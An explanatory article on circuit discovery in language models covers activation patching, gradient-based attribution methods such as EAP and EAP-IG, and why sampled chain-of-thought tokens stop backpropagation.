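# Why circuit discovery stops at a single forward pass, and how sampled chains of thought block gradient-based attribution

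## What is a circuit, and how does a reasoning model produce its answer?

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to recover the algorithms inside a trained neural network from its internal numbers. A circuit is a part of the network, usually a small one, that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) dates the shift towards circuits to 2022. Until then, most researchers studied single neurons or features, but some then began to trace the whole path from input to output.

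Most circuit discovery research studies how a model predicts one next word. Little of it covers the long stretch of working that reasoning models generate before they answer. Understanding why requires knowing how running a language model once differs from running it thousands of times in a row on its own output.

### One forward pass

Most readers would continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small does too. OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and interpretability researchers still use it, largely because it is small enough to analyze in detail.

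The model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries, and the sentence about Mary and John is 14 tokens long. A forward pass is one run of the network over a text, and it gives each token on the list a probability of coming next.

At the start of the pass, the model turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a row of 768 numbers. The 14 vectors, one for each position, then go through twelve layers. Each layer adds its results to the vectors instead of replacing them. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) likens it to a shared memory, because any later layer can use what an earlier layer added.

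Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, then copies over a transformed version of the information there according to those weights. At the final "to" of the example, a head might put most of its weight on "Mary" and add something to the residual stream that makes "Mary" a likelier continuation. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer, 144 in all. The MLP part works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result and adds its contribution back to the stream.

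After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into 50,257 scores, called logits. The softmax turns these into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*l*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*l*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *l*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 3, "Mary" is about 20 times as probable.

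### The parts that one can score

Heads and neurons are built into the architecture, but neurons are awkward units of explanation. Sawant and Krejčí describe a problem called superposition, in which a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to a mix of unrelated things.

The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Researchers train this second, much simpler network to rewrite an activation (the value that some internal part takes on a given input) as a sum

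*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + …

Here the *v*'s are fixed directions, *b* is a constant, and nearly all the amounts *f* are zero on any one token. Each direction is an SAE feature. In the example, we might hope to find a feature that is active on the second "John" and marks a name that has already occurred. The sum only approximates the activation, so the features always leave out some of the computation. A transcoder is similar, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and reproduces the layer's output using the same kind of sparse features.

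A component can be a neuron, an attention head, a single coordinate of the residual stream, or an SAE feature. The choice matters in practice, but the logic of circuit discovery is the same for each.

### Circuits, and how to test for one

One can draw a forward pass as a graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) uses attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes, and draws an edge from one node to a later one when the later node takes as input what the earlier one added to the residual stream. The graph has no loops. A circuit is a subgraph containing only some of the nodes and edges.

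Any subgraph would satisfy that, so the definition needs a test of whether the subgraph accounts for the behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. A researcher chooses a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour and a number that measures it, then intervenes on the network's parts to see which matter. Let *G* be the full graph, *H* the candidate circuit, *x* an ordinary prompt and *x*′ an altered one. The researcher runs the model on *x*, but gives every edge outside *H* the value it would have on *x*′, and computes a distance *D*(*G*(*x*), *H*(*x*, *x*′)) between the output of the full model and that of the circuit. If the average distance over many pairs of prompts is small, *H* accounts for the behaviour.

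The sentence about Mary and John is the field's standard example. The task is indirect object identification, which means finding the person who receives something when the giver's name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for it in GPT-2 small, and researchers still test new methods on this task. For instance, *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses it as one of two tasks to train a program that searches the model's 144 heads for circuits.

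The basic intervention is activation patching. In this example, the clean prompt is the original sentence, and the corrupted prompt changes one word so that the right answer becomes "John": "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Both prompts have 14 tokens, and their positions match one to one. The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Many components make names in general more likely after "gave a drink to", and the subtraction cancels their effect because they raise both logits equally.

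The researcher runs the model three times. The first run uses the clean prompt and the second uses the corrupted one, and the researcher stores all the activations from both. The third run uses the clean prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of a single head with its value from the corrupted run, and everything downstream of that head is recomputed. Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and +1 in the patched run. Replacing one head's output has then moved the logit difference 2 of the 6 units from the clean value to the corrupted one. The model still favours "Mary", but the odds are now less than 3 to 1, down from 20 to 1. If replacing a head's output leaves the difference at +3, that head probably has no part in the circuit, at least on this pair of prompts.

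The swap also works in the other direction, with a clean value going into the corrupted run. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, this tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ because networks often contain backup routes that take over when one component fails. Some researchers use zero or an average instead of a value from another prompt, and this choice can change which circuit they find.

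Extraction can also yield different circuits for the same task, which is another reason to say "a circuit" rather than "the circuit". Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a single copying task, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits had different edges, yet those from prompts with rare tokens worked on prompts with common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance. Calling a subgraph a circuit therefore means claiming that it is enough to produce a behaviour, and another subgraph may do so equally well.

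### From one token to a chain of thought

So far the model has only produced a list of probabilities. To generate text, software outside the network draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends the token to the prompt, and the network runs again on the longer text. If the software draws "Mary", the next forward pass covers 15 tokens and might put most of its probability on a full stop. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end.

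A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. With a logit difference of 3, "Mary" is 20 times as likely as "John" at temperature 1, about 4.5 times as likely at temperature 2 and about 400 times as likely at temperature 0.5. In the limit of zero temperature, the software always picks the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same text each time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, use it in their experiments on reasoning models to make the results reproducible.

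A chain of thought is text in which a model works through intermediate steps between the question and the answer. Users first obtained such text by asking for it in the prompt. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought by default, often through reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to generate text that led to a correct final answer. If asked who received the drink, such a model might begin "John is the one giving, so the other person must be". On a second run, it might begin "There are two people in the sentence" and reach the same answer or a different one.

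Li and colleagues write the process as (τ, *y*) = *F*(**x**), where **x** is the question, τ = (*a*₁, …, *a*_T) is the trace of sampled tokens, and *y* is the answer. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the question and all earlier tokens, so small uncertainties compound. If every token had a 99% chance of being the same on a second run, two traces of 1,000 tokens would be identical about once in 23,000 attempts.

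The model runs one forward pass for each token it generates, so an answer that follows 5,000 tokens of working comes after about 5,000 passes. In practice, the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but the text determines those results. Given the question and the weights, the only new information that one pass contributes to the next is the sampled token.

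Unlike activations, the text of a reasoning trace can be read directly. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) counts monitoring a model through its written reasoning as one form of interpretability. Circuit discovery instead tries to identify which heads, neurons or features caused the model to produce that particular text and, through it, the answer.

### Gradients, and the claim about sampled text

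Let *m* be the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and let *h* be one number inside the network, such as one coordinate of a head's output. The derivative ∂*m*/∂*h* is a slope, so if *h* rises by a tiny amount, *m* changes by that amount times the slope. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all the internal numbers. Backpropagation computes them all in a single sweep from the output back towards the input, using the chain rule. If *h* affects *m* only through an intermediate number *u*, then ∂*m*/∂*h* equals ∂*m*/∂*u* times ∂*u*/∂*h*, and if several routes lead from *h* to *m*, their products add up. The sweep takes roughly as much compute as a couple of forward passes, however many numbers the network contains, but every step along the way must have a usable slope.

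Developers train models with backpropagation, which computes gradients with respect to the weights, the adjustable connection strengths that a model keeps after training. In circuit discovery, the weights stay fixed and the gradients are taken with respect to the activations. Attribution is a score of how much a component contributes to a chosen output measure. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate, for all components at once, what activation patching would find.

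"Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients" is an Alignment Forum post by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher formerly at Redwood Research and FAR.AI and a co-author of the paper by Conmy and colleagues. It dates from late November 2025 at the earliest, because it refers readers to two earlier explainers of its mathematics, and Garriga-Alonso published the second part of that series on 19 November. He argues that circuit discovery has kept to single forward passes because the algorithms that attribute behaviour to individual neurons or features depend on gradients, and "you can't take a gradient through the sampled chain of thought". He then questions whether this obstacle is final and proposes a way round it using a technique from reinforcement learning.

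His explanation holds only if attribution depends on gradients and sampling blocks them. The Mary and John experiment gives some reason to doubt the first condition, since it used three forward passes and no derivatives.

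## Why do circuit-finding methods rely on gradients?

The experiment on Mary and John didn't need gradients because it tested a single head. Finding a circuit means testing every part that might belong to it, and exact patching takes a lot of compute when there are many parts.

### What exact patching costs

After the clean and corrupted runs, activation patching takes one forward pass for each component. A network divided into 10,000 components therefore needs 10,000 patched runs for a single pair of prompts. Researchers usually average over many pairs, since a circuit should account for a behaviour and not just one sentence, and a hundred pairs would take a million patched runs.

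Edges far outnumber components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. There are so many because any component can use what any earlier component added to the residual stream. Each head also takes three inputs from the stream: a query and a key, which together set the attention weights, and a value, which supplies the information to copy. With layers numbered from 0 to 11, a head in layer ℓ can receive the original token vectors and the outputs of 13 components in each earlier layer, which makes 3 × (1 + 13ℓ) incoming edges. This adds up to 31,320 edges across all heads. The MLP blocks add another 1,014 and the final output adds 157.

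For SAE features, the number of patched runs depends on how sparse the features are. If each of the twelve layers has an autoencoder with 16,000 features, the 14 tokens of the sentence give about 2.7 million feature values. Most are zero in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. The first nine tokens are also the same in both prompts, and no information flows from later tokens to earlier ones, so the activations at those positions match too. That leaves five positions. If 50 features are active at each layer and position in each run, at most 100 can differ, so patching takes at most 6,000 runs, which a small model can finish in minutes.

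Long prompts and large models require far more runs. With 1,000 tokens, 40 layers and a changed word near the beginning, the same assumptions give about 4 million runs for one pair of prompts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) considers individual neurons in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B. Counting each neuron separately at each position, a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neurons to patch. Patching each one once would take about ten months, even at a hundred forward passes a second.

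### One slope for every component

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. Let *h* be a component's value on the clean prompt and *h*′ its value on the corrupted one, and write *m*(*h*) for the logit difference as a function of that component alone, with the rest of the clean run left as it was. Patching measures *m*(*h*′) − *m*(*h*). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function with a straight line that has the same value and slope at *h*:

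*m*(*h*′) ≈ *m*(*h*) + (*h*′ − *h*) · ∂*m*/∂*h*

The estimated effect of patching is therefore (*h*′ − *h*) · ∂*m*/∂*h*, the change from the clean value to the corrupted value, times the gradient. If *h* is a list of numbers, such as a head's output, the estimate is the sum of each number's change times its own slope.

In the earlier example, patching a head lowered the logit difference by 2. Suppose that only one coordinate of the head's output differs between the two prompts. Its value is 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the slope of the logit difference at the clean value is 0.5. The estimate is (1 − 4) × 0.5 = −1.5, which has the right sign and roughly the right size. It is off by 0.5 because the logit difference does not change linearly as the coordinate goes from 4 to 1.

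The clean forward pass gives *h* for every component, the corrupted forward pass gives *h*′, and one backward pass from *m* through the clean run gives all the slopes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, scoring 10,000 components takes about as much as four forward passes, and this total barely depends on the number of components.

Backpropagation makes this work because a single backward pass gives the slopes for all components at once, provided they are all slopes of the same output measure. One could also measure a slope by nudging a component slightly and running the model again, but that takes one run per component and saves no computation.

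Gradients also save computation for SAE features. By the chain rule, the slope of *m* with respect to the amount *f*₁ of a feature is the dot product of the feature's direction *v*₁ with ∂*m*/∂*x*, where *x* is the activation that the autoencoder rewrites. Once the backward pass has computed ∂*m*/∂*x*, finding the slope for each additional feature takes one dot product.

Neel Nanda, who later co-wrote the paper by Kramár and colleagues, introduced the method to interpretability under the name attribution patching. Several years earlier, researchers trying to make neural networks smaller had used similar expansions to estimate which parts they could remove.

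### Scoring the edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned the estimate into a complete method for finding circuits, called edge attribution patching or EAP. Take an edge from a component *u* to a later component *v*. What *v* receives is the sum of the outputs of everything upstream, so a small change in *u*'s contribution has the same effect as an equal change in *v*'s input. The score of the edge is therefore

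(*h*ᵤ′ − *h*ᵤ) · ∂*m*/∂(input of *v*)

and a single backward pass is still enough for all 32,491 edges. EAP averages the absolute scores over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges and keeps as many from the top of the list as the researcher wants.

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks whose circuits people had already worked out by hand, measuring how well it and other methods separated the edges in each circuit from the rest. EAP did best on two of the tasks, and a version of ACDC, the search method of Conmy and colleagues, did best on the third. The comparison includes exact patching for only one task, because the other two used GPT-2 small models, on which it required too much compute.

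EAP found good circuits even though its estimates for individual edges were poor. On a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, the EAP scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects (*R*² = 0.27), and on average they were about twice as large as the true effects. Choosing edges only requires separating the important ones from the unimportant ones, and a score can be wrong by a factor of two and still do that. However, agreement with hand-made circuits is limited evidence that the circuits are good, because hand-made circuits contain mistakes, as both Conmy and colleagues and Syed and colleagues acknowledge.

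Hanna and colleagues instead corrupted every edge outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's performance survived, on a scale where 1 means all of it and 0 means no better than the fully corrupted model. By this measure, EAP sometimes failed badly. On a subject–verb agreement task ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), its circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, because EAP had given too low a score to the essential edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block. At 100 and 200 edges, nothing remained of the circuits after Hanna and colleagues removed components that had no path from the input or no path to the output.

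### When the slope is flat

Some of these failures come from taking the slope at a single point. Suppose the output is min(*a*, 1), which rises with *a* until *a* reaches 1 and stays flat after that. The component *a* is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. But the gradient at *a* = 2 is 0, so attribution patching scores *a* at 0. At the corrupted value, the gradient is 1, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an estimate twice as large as the true effect.

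Integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which input words or pixels matter to a network, averages the slope along the whole path between the two values. Here the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives 1. For a smooth function of one variable, this method always gives the right answer because adding up the slopes along a path recovers the total change. In practice, researchers average the slope at a few points. With points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the estimate is 0.8 instead of 1, which is still much better than 0.

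Real networks have many flat regions. Attention weights come from a softmax, and when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to its inputs barely alter that weight. Suppose changing one key lowers a head's attention score for a token, relative to the alternatives, from 8 to −2. The weight on that token falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, but the slope at 8 predicts a fall of only 0.003. Kramár and colleagues found that such errors made attribution patching miss many important queries and keys. They address this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which adds less compute than two forward passes.

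Kramár and colleagues also describe an error unrelated to flat slopes. A component may raise the output along one route through the network and lower it along another. If these contributions are +10 and −9, the total effect is 1. A 10% error that turns −9 into −9.9 shrinks the estimate to 0.1, so a component that matters can end up far down the list. They reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time removing that layer's contribution to the gradient, and averaging the absolute scores.

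EAP-IG, the method of Hanna and colleagues, brings integrated gradients to edges. One way to describe it uses the notation of Garriga-Alonso, who gives each edge (or component) *j* a number *z*ⱼ that controls how far it belongs to the circuit. The edge then carries the value

*z*ⱼ*h*ⱼ + (1 − *z*ⱼ)*h*ⱼ′

This is the clean value at *z*ⱼ = 1, where the edge is fully in the circuit, and the corrupted value at *z*ⱼ = 0, where the edge is out. A circuit has only zeros and ones, but allowing fractions makes the output measure differentiable with respect to *z*. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to *z*ⱼ is (*h*ⱼ − *h*ⱼ′) · ∂*m*/∂*h*ⱼ when every edge is at its clean value. This is the attribution patching score with its sign reversed, because the score describes removing the edge and the derivative describes adding it. Integrated gradients amounts to moving all the *z*'s together from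 0 to 1 and adding up the derivatives along the way.

Hanna and colleagues' own version is slightly different. It blends the clean and corrupted token vectors at the start of the network, then runs the model on the blend to compute the intermediate activations. They found five steps to be enough, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. It can also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, because the divergence has nonzero slopes on a blended input. EAP cannot use it because the divergence between the clean model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, where all the slopes are zero too.

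On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. The gain in faithfulness was about 0.1 on a task that asks for a year later than a given one, at least 0.2 on a task about countries and their capitals, and much larger on subject–verb agreement. But on indirect object identification, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by exact patching soon passed 0.8. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG with blended inputs has the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods.

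Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores correlate better with exact patching scores, but their total error is not consistently smaller. A toy example suggests one reason why EAP-IG could still find better circuits. Let the output be min(*a* + *b*, 1), where components *a* and *b* are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either one alone leaves the output at 1, so exact patching scores both at 0, and a circuit built from those scores would omit both. Integrated gradients scores each at 0.5, which is wrong as an estimate of the effect of patching one component but gives a better circuit because it keeps both.

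### Circuits made of features

Samuel Marks and colleagues applied the same estimates to SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). The nodes in their graph are features, plus nodes for the part of each activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A feature's score is its change between the two prompts times a gradient or, for a slower but more accurate estimate, times an average of gradients along a path. Hanna and colleagues, whose own path blends token vectors, report that blending node outputs as Marks and colleagues do performs about as well but takes longer, because the amount of computation grows with the model's depth.

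Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), use gradients in another way. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers, and replace the MLP blocks with it, adding an error term for whatever it misses. They then run the model on a single prompt and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. In this frozen model, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, plus contributions from the token vectors, the error terms and a constant. The edge from one feature to another is the earlier feature's activation times the corresponding weight.

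A backward pass through the frozen model produces these weights. The remaining paths between features are linear, so their slopes are constant and the weights are exact, but only within the frozen model. Freezing the attention weights leaves out the computation that determined which earlier tokens each head attends to, and for some behaviours that is most of what one would like to explain. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* provides some independent check on the approach by training cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and testing whether they recover the known circuit for the later-year task.

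### Are gradients necessary?

ACDC searches for a circuit without using gradients. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output, one edge at a time. For each edge, it swaps in the corrupted value, runs the model, and measures how much the KL divergence from the full model's output increases. If the increase is smaller than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On the later-year task in GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which people had already found by hand.

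Because ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place, it handles some interactions that separate scores miss. In the example of min(*a* + *b*, 1), it removes whichever component it tests first and keeps the other, which has then become indispensable. But Conmy and colleagues report that the result depends heavily on the threshold and the output measure, and that the algorithm tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. It also needs about one forward pass per edge for every pair of prompts. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most of the edges, then running ACDC on the rest. This combination did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

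Other searches also rely on interventions. Khadka's program sets the output of one head at a time to zero, and its reward is the damage to the task minus the damage to ordinary next-word prediction. Gradients are used to train the program's own weights, but they don't pass through GPT-2. Kramár and colleagues tried patching random groups of components together, then estimated each component's effect as the average result of the runs that included it minus the average of the runs that did not. If effects roughly add up, every run provides information about every component. In models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this and their other gradient-free shortcuts beat patching one component at a time, but attribution patching beat all of them.

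Some fast methods don't use gradients. Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita's *Information Flow Routes* (2024) builds a graph from a single forward pass. Wherever the network adds vectors together, the method scores each vector by how close it is to the sum, keeps those above a threshold, and follows them back towards the input. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a later method, ACC++, which also uses one forward pass and traces information through the matrices that determine attention weights.

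These methods measure something different from gradient-based methods, though. For example, a head may add a large vector to the residual stream that raises the logits for "Mary" and "John" equally. Information flow routes would count the head as important, even though it doesn't change the difference between the two logits. Gradients give a quick estimate of how much every component affects an output measure that the researcher has chosen. The table compares the compute required for GPT-2 small.

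| Method | Passes for one pair of prompts | Gradient through the studied model? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | about 32,500 forward | No |
| ACDC | about 32,500 forward | No |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | Yes |
| EAP-IG with five steps | about 6 forward, 5 backward | Yes |
| Information flow routes | 1 forward, on one prompt | No |

Garriga-Alonso's statement that attribution algorithms need gradients is therefore too strong if taken literally, but it fairly describes the methods that are practical for large models with fine-grained components. The distinction matters for reasoning models because an intervention does not require the output to vary smoothly with the model's internals. A researcher could in principle measure an intervention's effect through sampled text as well, although this would require many repeated rollouts.

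Gradients can also be used to optimize a whole circuit, not just to score each edge once. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) uses gradient descent to adjust all the *z*'s together until most are 0 and the remaining circuit still matches the full model. This takes many backward passes, but it accounts for interactions between edges that a single linear estimate misses. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) likewise attributes EAP's missed interactions to its linear approximation. Edge pruning did better than EAP and ACDC on the more complex tasks. With 100,000 examples, it was the most faithful of the three by a wide margin and also the fastest, ahead even of ACDC, which searches without gradients.

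### One task, several circuits

There may be more than one circuit to find, even when scores are fast and accurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared 75 circuits found by ACDC, so gradient errors cannot explain the differences between them. The researchers point instead to redundancy. When two edges can do the same work, a method that removes edges one by one has to keep one of them, and a slight change in the prompts can change which one it keeps, much as the order of testing did with *a* and *b*.

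They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the method had rejected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. To check that their own tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The circuits then differed in what they computed as well as in their edges, and the tests detected the difference.

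In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) do find such differences within ordinary tasks. They made variants of four tasks, for instance by adding a third person to the sentence about Mary and John or by making it passive. They then tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

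This need not contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, who warn against reading different circuits as different mechanisms, because the two studies changed different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly studied copying and varied how common the words were. Rai and colleagues included a similar copying task, in which all nine pairs transferred in both directions. Their failures came from tasks where the variants changed the sentence structure, the number of names or the position of the answer. A failure to transfer is therefore stronger evidence of a difference in mechanism than a difference in edges alone, which is weak evidence.

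High faithfulness does not show that a circuit represents a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in one or both of the separate circuits. Averaging attribution scores over prompts had merged two mechanisms into one graph.

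In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to learn a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then learned another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, which is 4.1% of the distinct edges across both and close to the overlap expected by chance. Both circuits got every example right.

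It is less clear that the model normally relies on both. An example counts as correct here if the correct name is more probable than the other one, which is a weaker requirement than reproducing the full model's logit difference. Chen and colleagues also set the removed edges to zero, and Conmy and colleagues had found that a similar mask-learning method, when it used zeros, could to some extent fit even networks with scrambled weights. This suggests that a search with enough freedom can assemble a working subgraph that plays little part in the ordinary computation. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a sparse, accurate subgraph must be the one the model uses.

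Variation between prompts also increases the computation needed without gradients. Rai and colleagues handle this variation by scoring every edge on each prompt separately and grouping prompts with similar scores before they look for circuits. They used 600 prompts per variant to find circuits. Patching every edge exactly on one such set would take about 19.5 million forward passes in GPT-2 small, compared with 1,200 forward and 600 backward passes with EAP.

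## What exactly breaks when a token is sampled?

Attribution patching and EAP-IG trace an output of a forward pass back to components in that pass. In a chain of thought, many of the components that influence the answer were active thousands of passes earlier. Part of their influence reaches later passes through sampled tokens, and ordinary backpropagation stops at each sampling step.

### One generation step

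Suppose a reasoning model has read the question about Mary and John and is about to write the first token of its chain of thought. The last layer outputs a vector at the final position, which the model converts into logits and then into probabilities. These operations are smooth, so a small change to an activation in an early layer changes every probability slightly.

The software then picks one token. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes this as inverse-transform sampling. In effect, the software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks a random point *u* on the line, and takes the token whose stretch contains *u*. The result is a whole number, the token's place on the list. At the start of the next pass, the model uses this number to look up the token's vector, called its embedding, in a table with one row for each token.

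Sampling blocks backpropagation because the choice jumps from one token to another instead of changing smoothly. It also discards a lot of information, replacing a probability for every token in the vocabulary with a single row of the embedding table. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of models that feed the vector straight back in without choosing a word, describes ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning as a series of such collapses, after each of which the model rereads its own output as text. This loss of information would not by itself stop backpropagation, since many smooth functions lose information too.

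### Where the slope disappears

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and the software picks A whenever *u* is below P(A). Let *u* be 0.3. If P(A) is 0.5, the token is A. It is still A if a change to some activation raises P(A) to 0.51 or lowers it to 0.49 or 0.35. Once P(A) falls to 0.3, the token switches to B, and the next pass starts from a different row of the table.

As a function of P(A), the token is flat except at 0.3, where it jumps. Its derivative is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jump. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along a route, so a single zero makes the whole route's contribution zero, however strongly the activation affects P(A) and however much the answer depends on the token. In practice, backpropagation software skips this calculation and treats the token number as a constant, as if a person had typed it, so the backward sweep ends at the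 embedding.

The activation can still affect the token even though the gradient is zero. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) explains the difficulty using a biased coin. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the average over many draws is P(A), which has a slope of 1 with respect to P(A). But the slope is 0 for almost any fixed draw, so averaging the slopes also gives 0. Raising P(A) from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the token only when the random number *u* falls between those two values, which happens in 1% of draws. A smaller rise changes the token less often, but each change is still a complete switch from B to A. The whole effect on the average comes from these rare switches, which the slope at a fixed draw misses.

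Backpropagation can work through a random draw. A program can draw a number from a normal distribution by computing μ + σε, where μ is the mean, σ the spread and ε random noise. Raising μ by 0.01 then raises every draw by 0.01, so backpropagation works as usual. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) give the general condition that one may average the slopes of individual draws only if the outcome is a continuous function of the parameter for every value of the noise. Sampling a token violates this condition because it is a choice among separate tokens.

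Although the gradient through the sampling step is zero, the outcome still has a slope with respect to the token's embedding. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) shows that, for common discrete variables, no choice of weights on this slope recovers the exact effect of changing the token for every differentiable function.

For example, suppose token B is at *x* = 0 and token A is at *x* = 1, and the outcome is either *f*(*x*) = *x* or *g*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³. Both functions are 0 at B and 1 at A, so the average of each rises with P(A) at a slope of 1. But *g* is flat at both points, so any weighted sum of its slopes there is 0. The slope at a token's embedding describes what would happen if that vector moved slightly, but changing the token replaces the vector with another row of the embedding matrix. A language model in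 ordinary use never runs on the vectors in between, so its usual training doesn't force the slopes at one token to predict what happens at another.

### Greedy decoding has the same defect

Greedy decoding removes the randomness but does not restore a useful gradient. If the logit of "Mary" leads that of "John" by 3, a small change to an activation might reduce the lead to 2.9, but the model still outputs "Mary". The token changes only when the lead crosses zero, so the output is again a step function with a slope of zero almost everywhere.

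*Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2017) describes this problem in translation models trained on their own greedy output. In its example, the correct translation is "The cat purrs" and the model produces "The dog barks". The mistake is "dog", since "barks" is a sensible word to follow it. But the gradient from the third word cannot pass back through the choice of the second, so the error at the third word trains the model to write "purrs" after "dog" and does nothing to correct the choice of "dog".

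Greedy decoding is worse than sampling in one way. With sampling, the average outcome over many draws changes smoothly with the activations. Greedy decoding produces only one trace for each question, so the average is that trace's outcome, which changes in jumps.

Mahale relays a measurement by the company Thinking Machines Lab that shows how abrupt the jumps are. The same prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd. They diverged because a server's arithmetic can give slightly different results depending on its load. Software that removed this dependence produced the same text all 1,000 times. The small differences had no visible effect until the 103rd token, where two candidates were presumably almost tied and a small difference was enough to change the rest of the text.

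### Two routes to the answer

Sampling leaves some paths from an early activation to the answer intact. When the model processes a token, each attention layer computes a key and a value for it. The KV cache stores these for later passes, as *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes. Suppose an SAE feature is active at position 50 of a 1,000-token trace. It changes the keys and values that later layers compute at position 50, and attention heads at position 1,000 can read those directly. Every operation on this path is a weighted sum, a softmax or another smooth function, so backpropagation can follow it.

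The feature also changes the probabilities for token 51 and, through attention, for every later token in the trace. If any of those tokens comes out differently, the model generates its answer from different text. Backpropagation cannot trace this effect because it passes through at least one sampling step.

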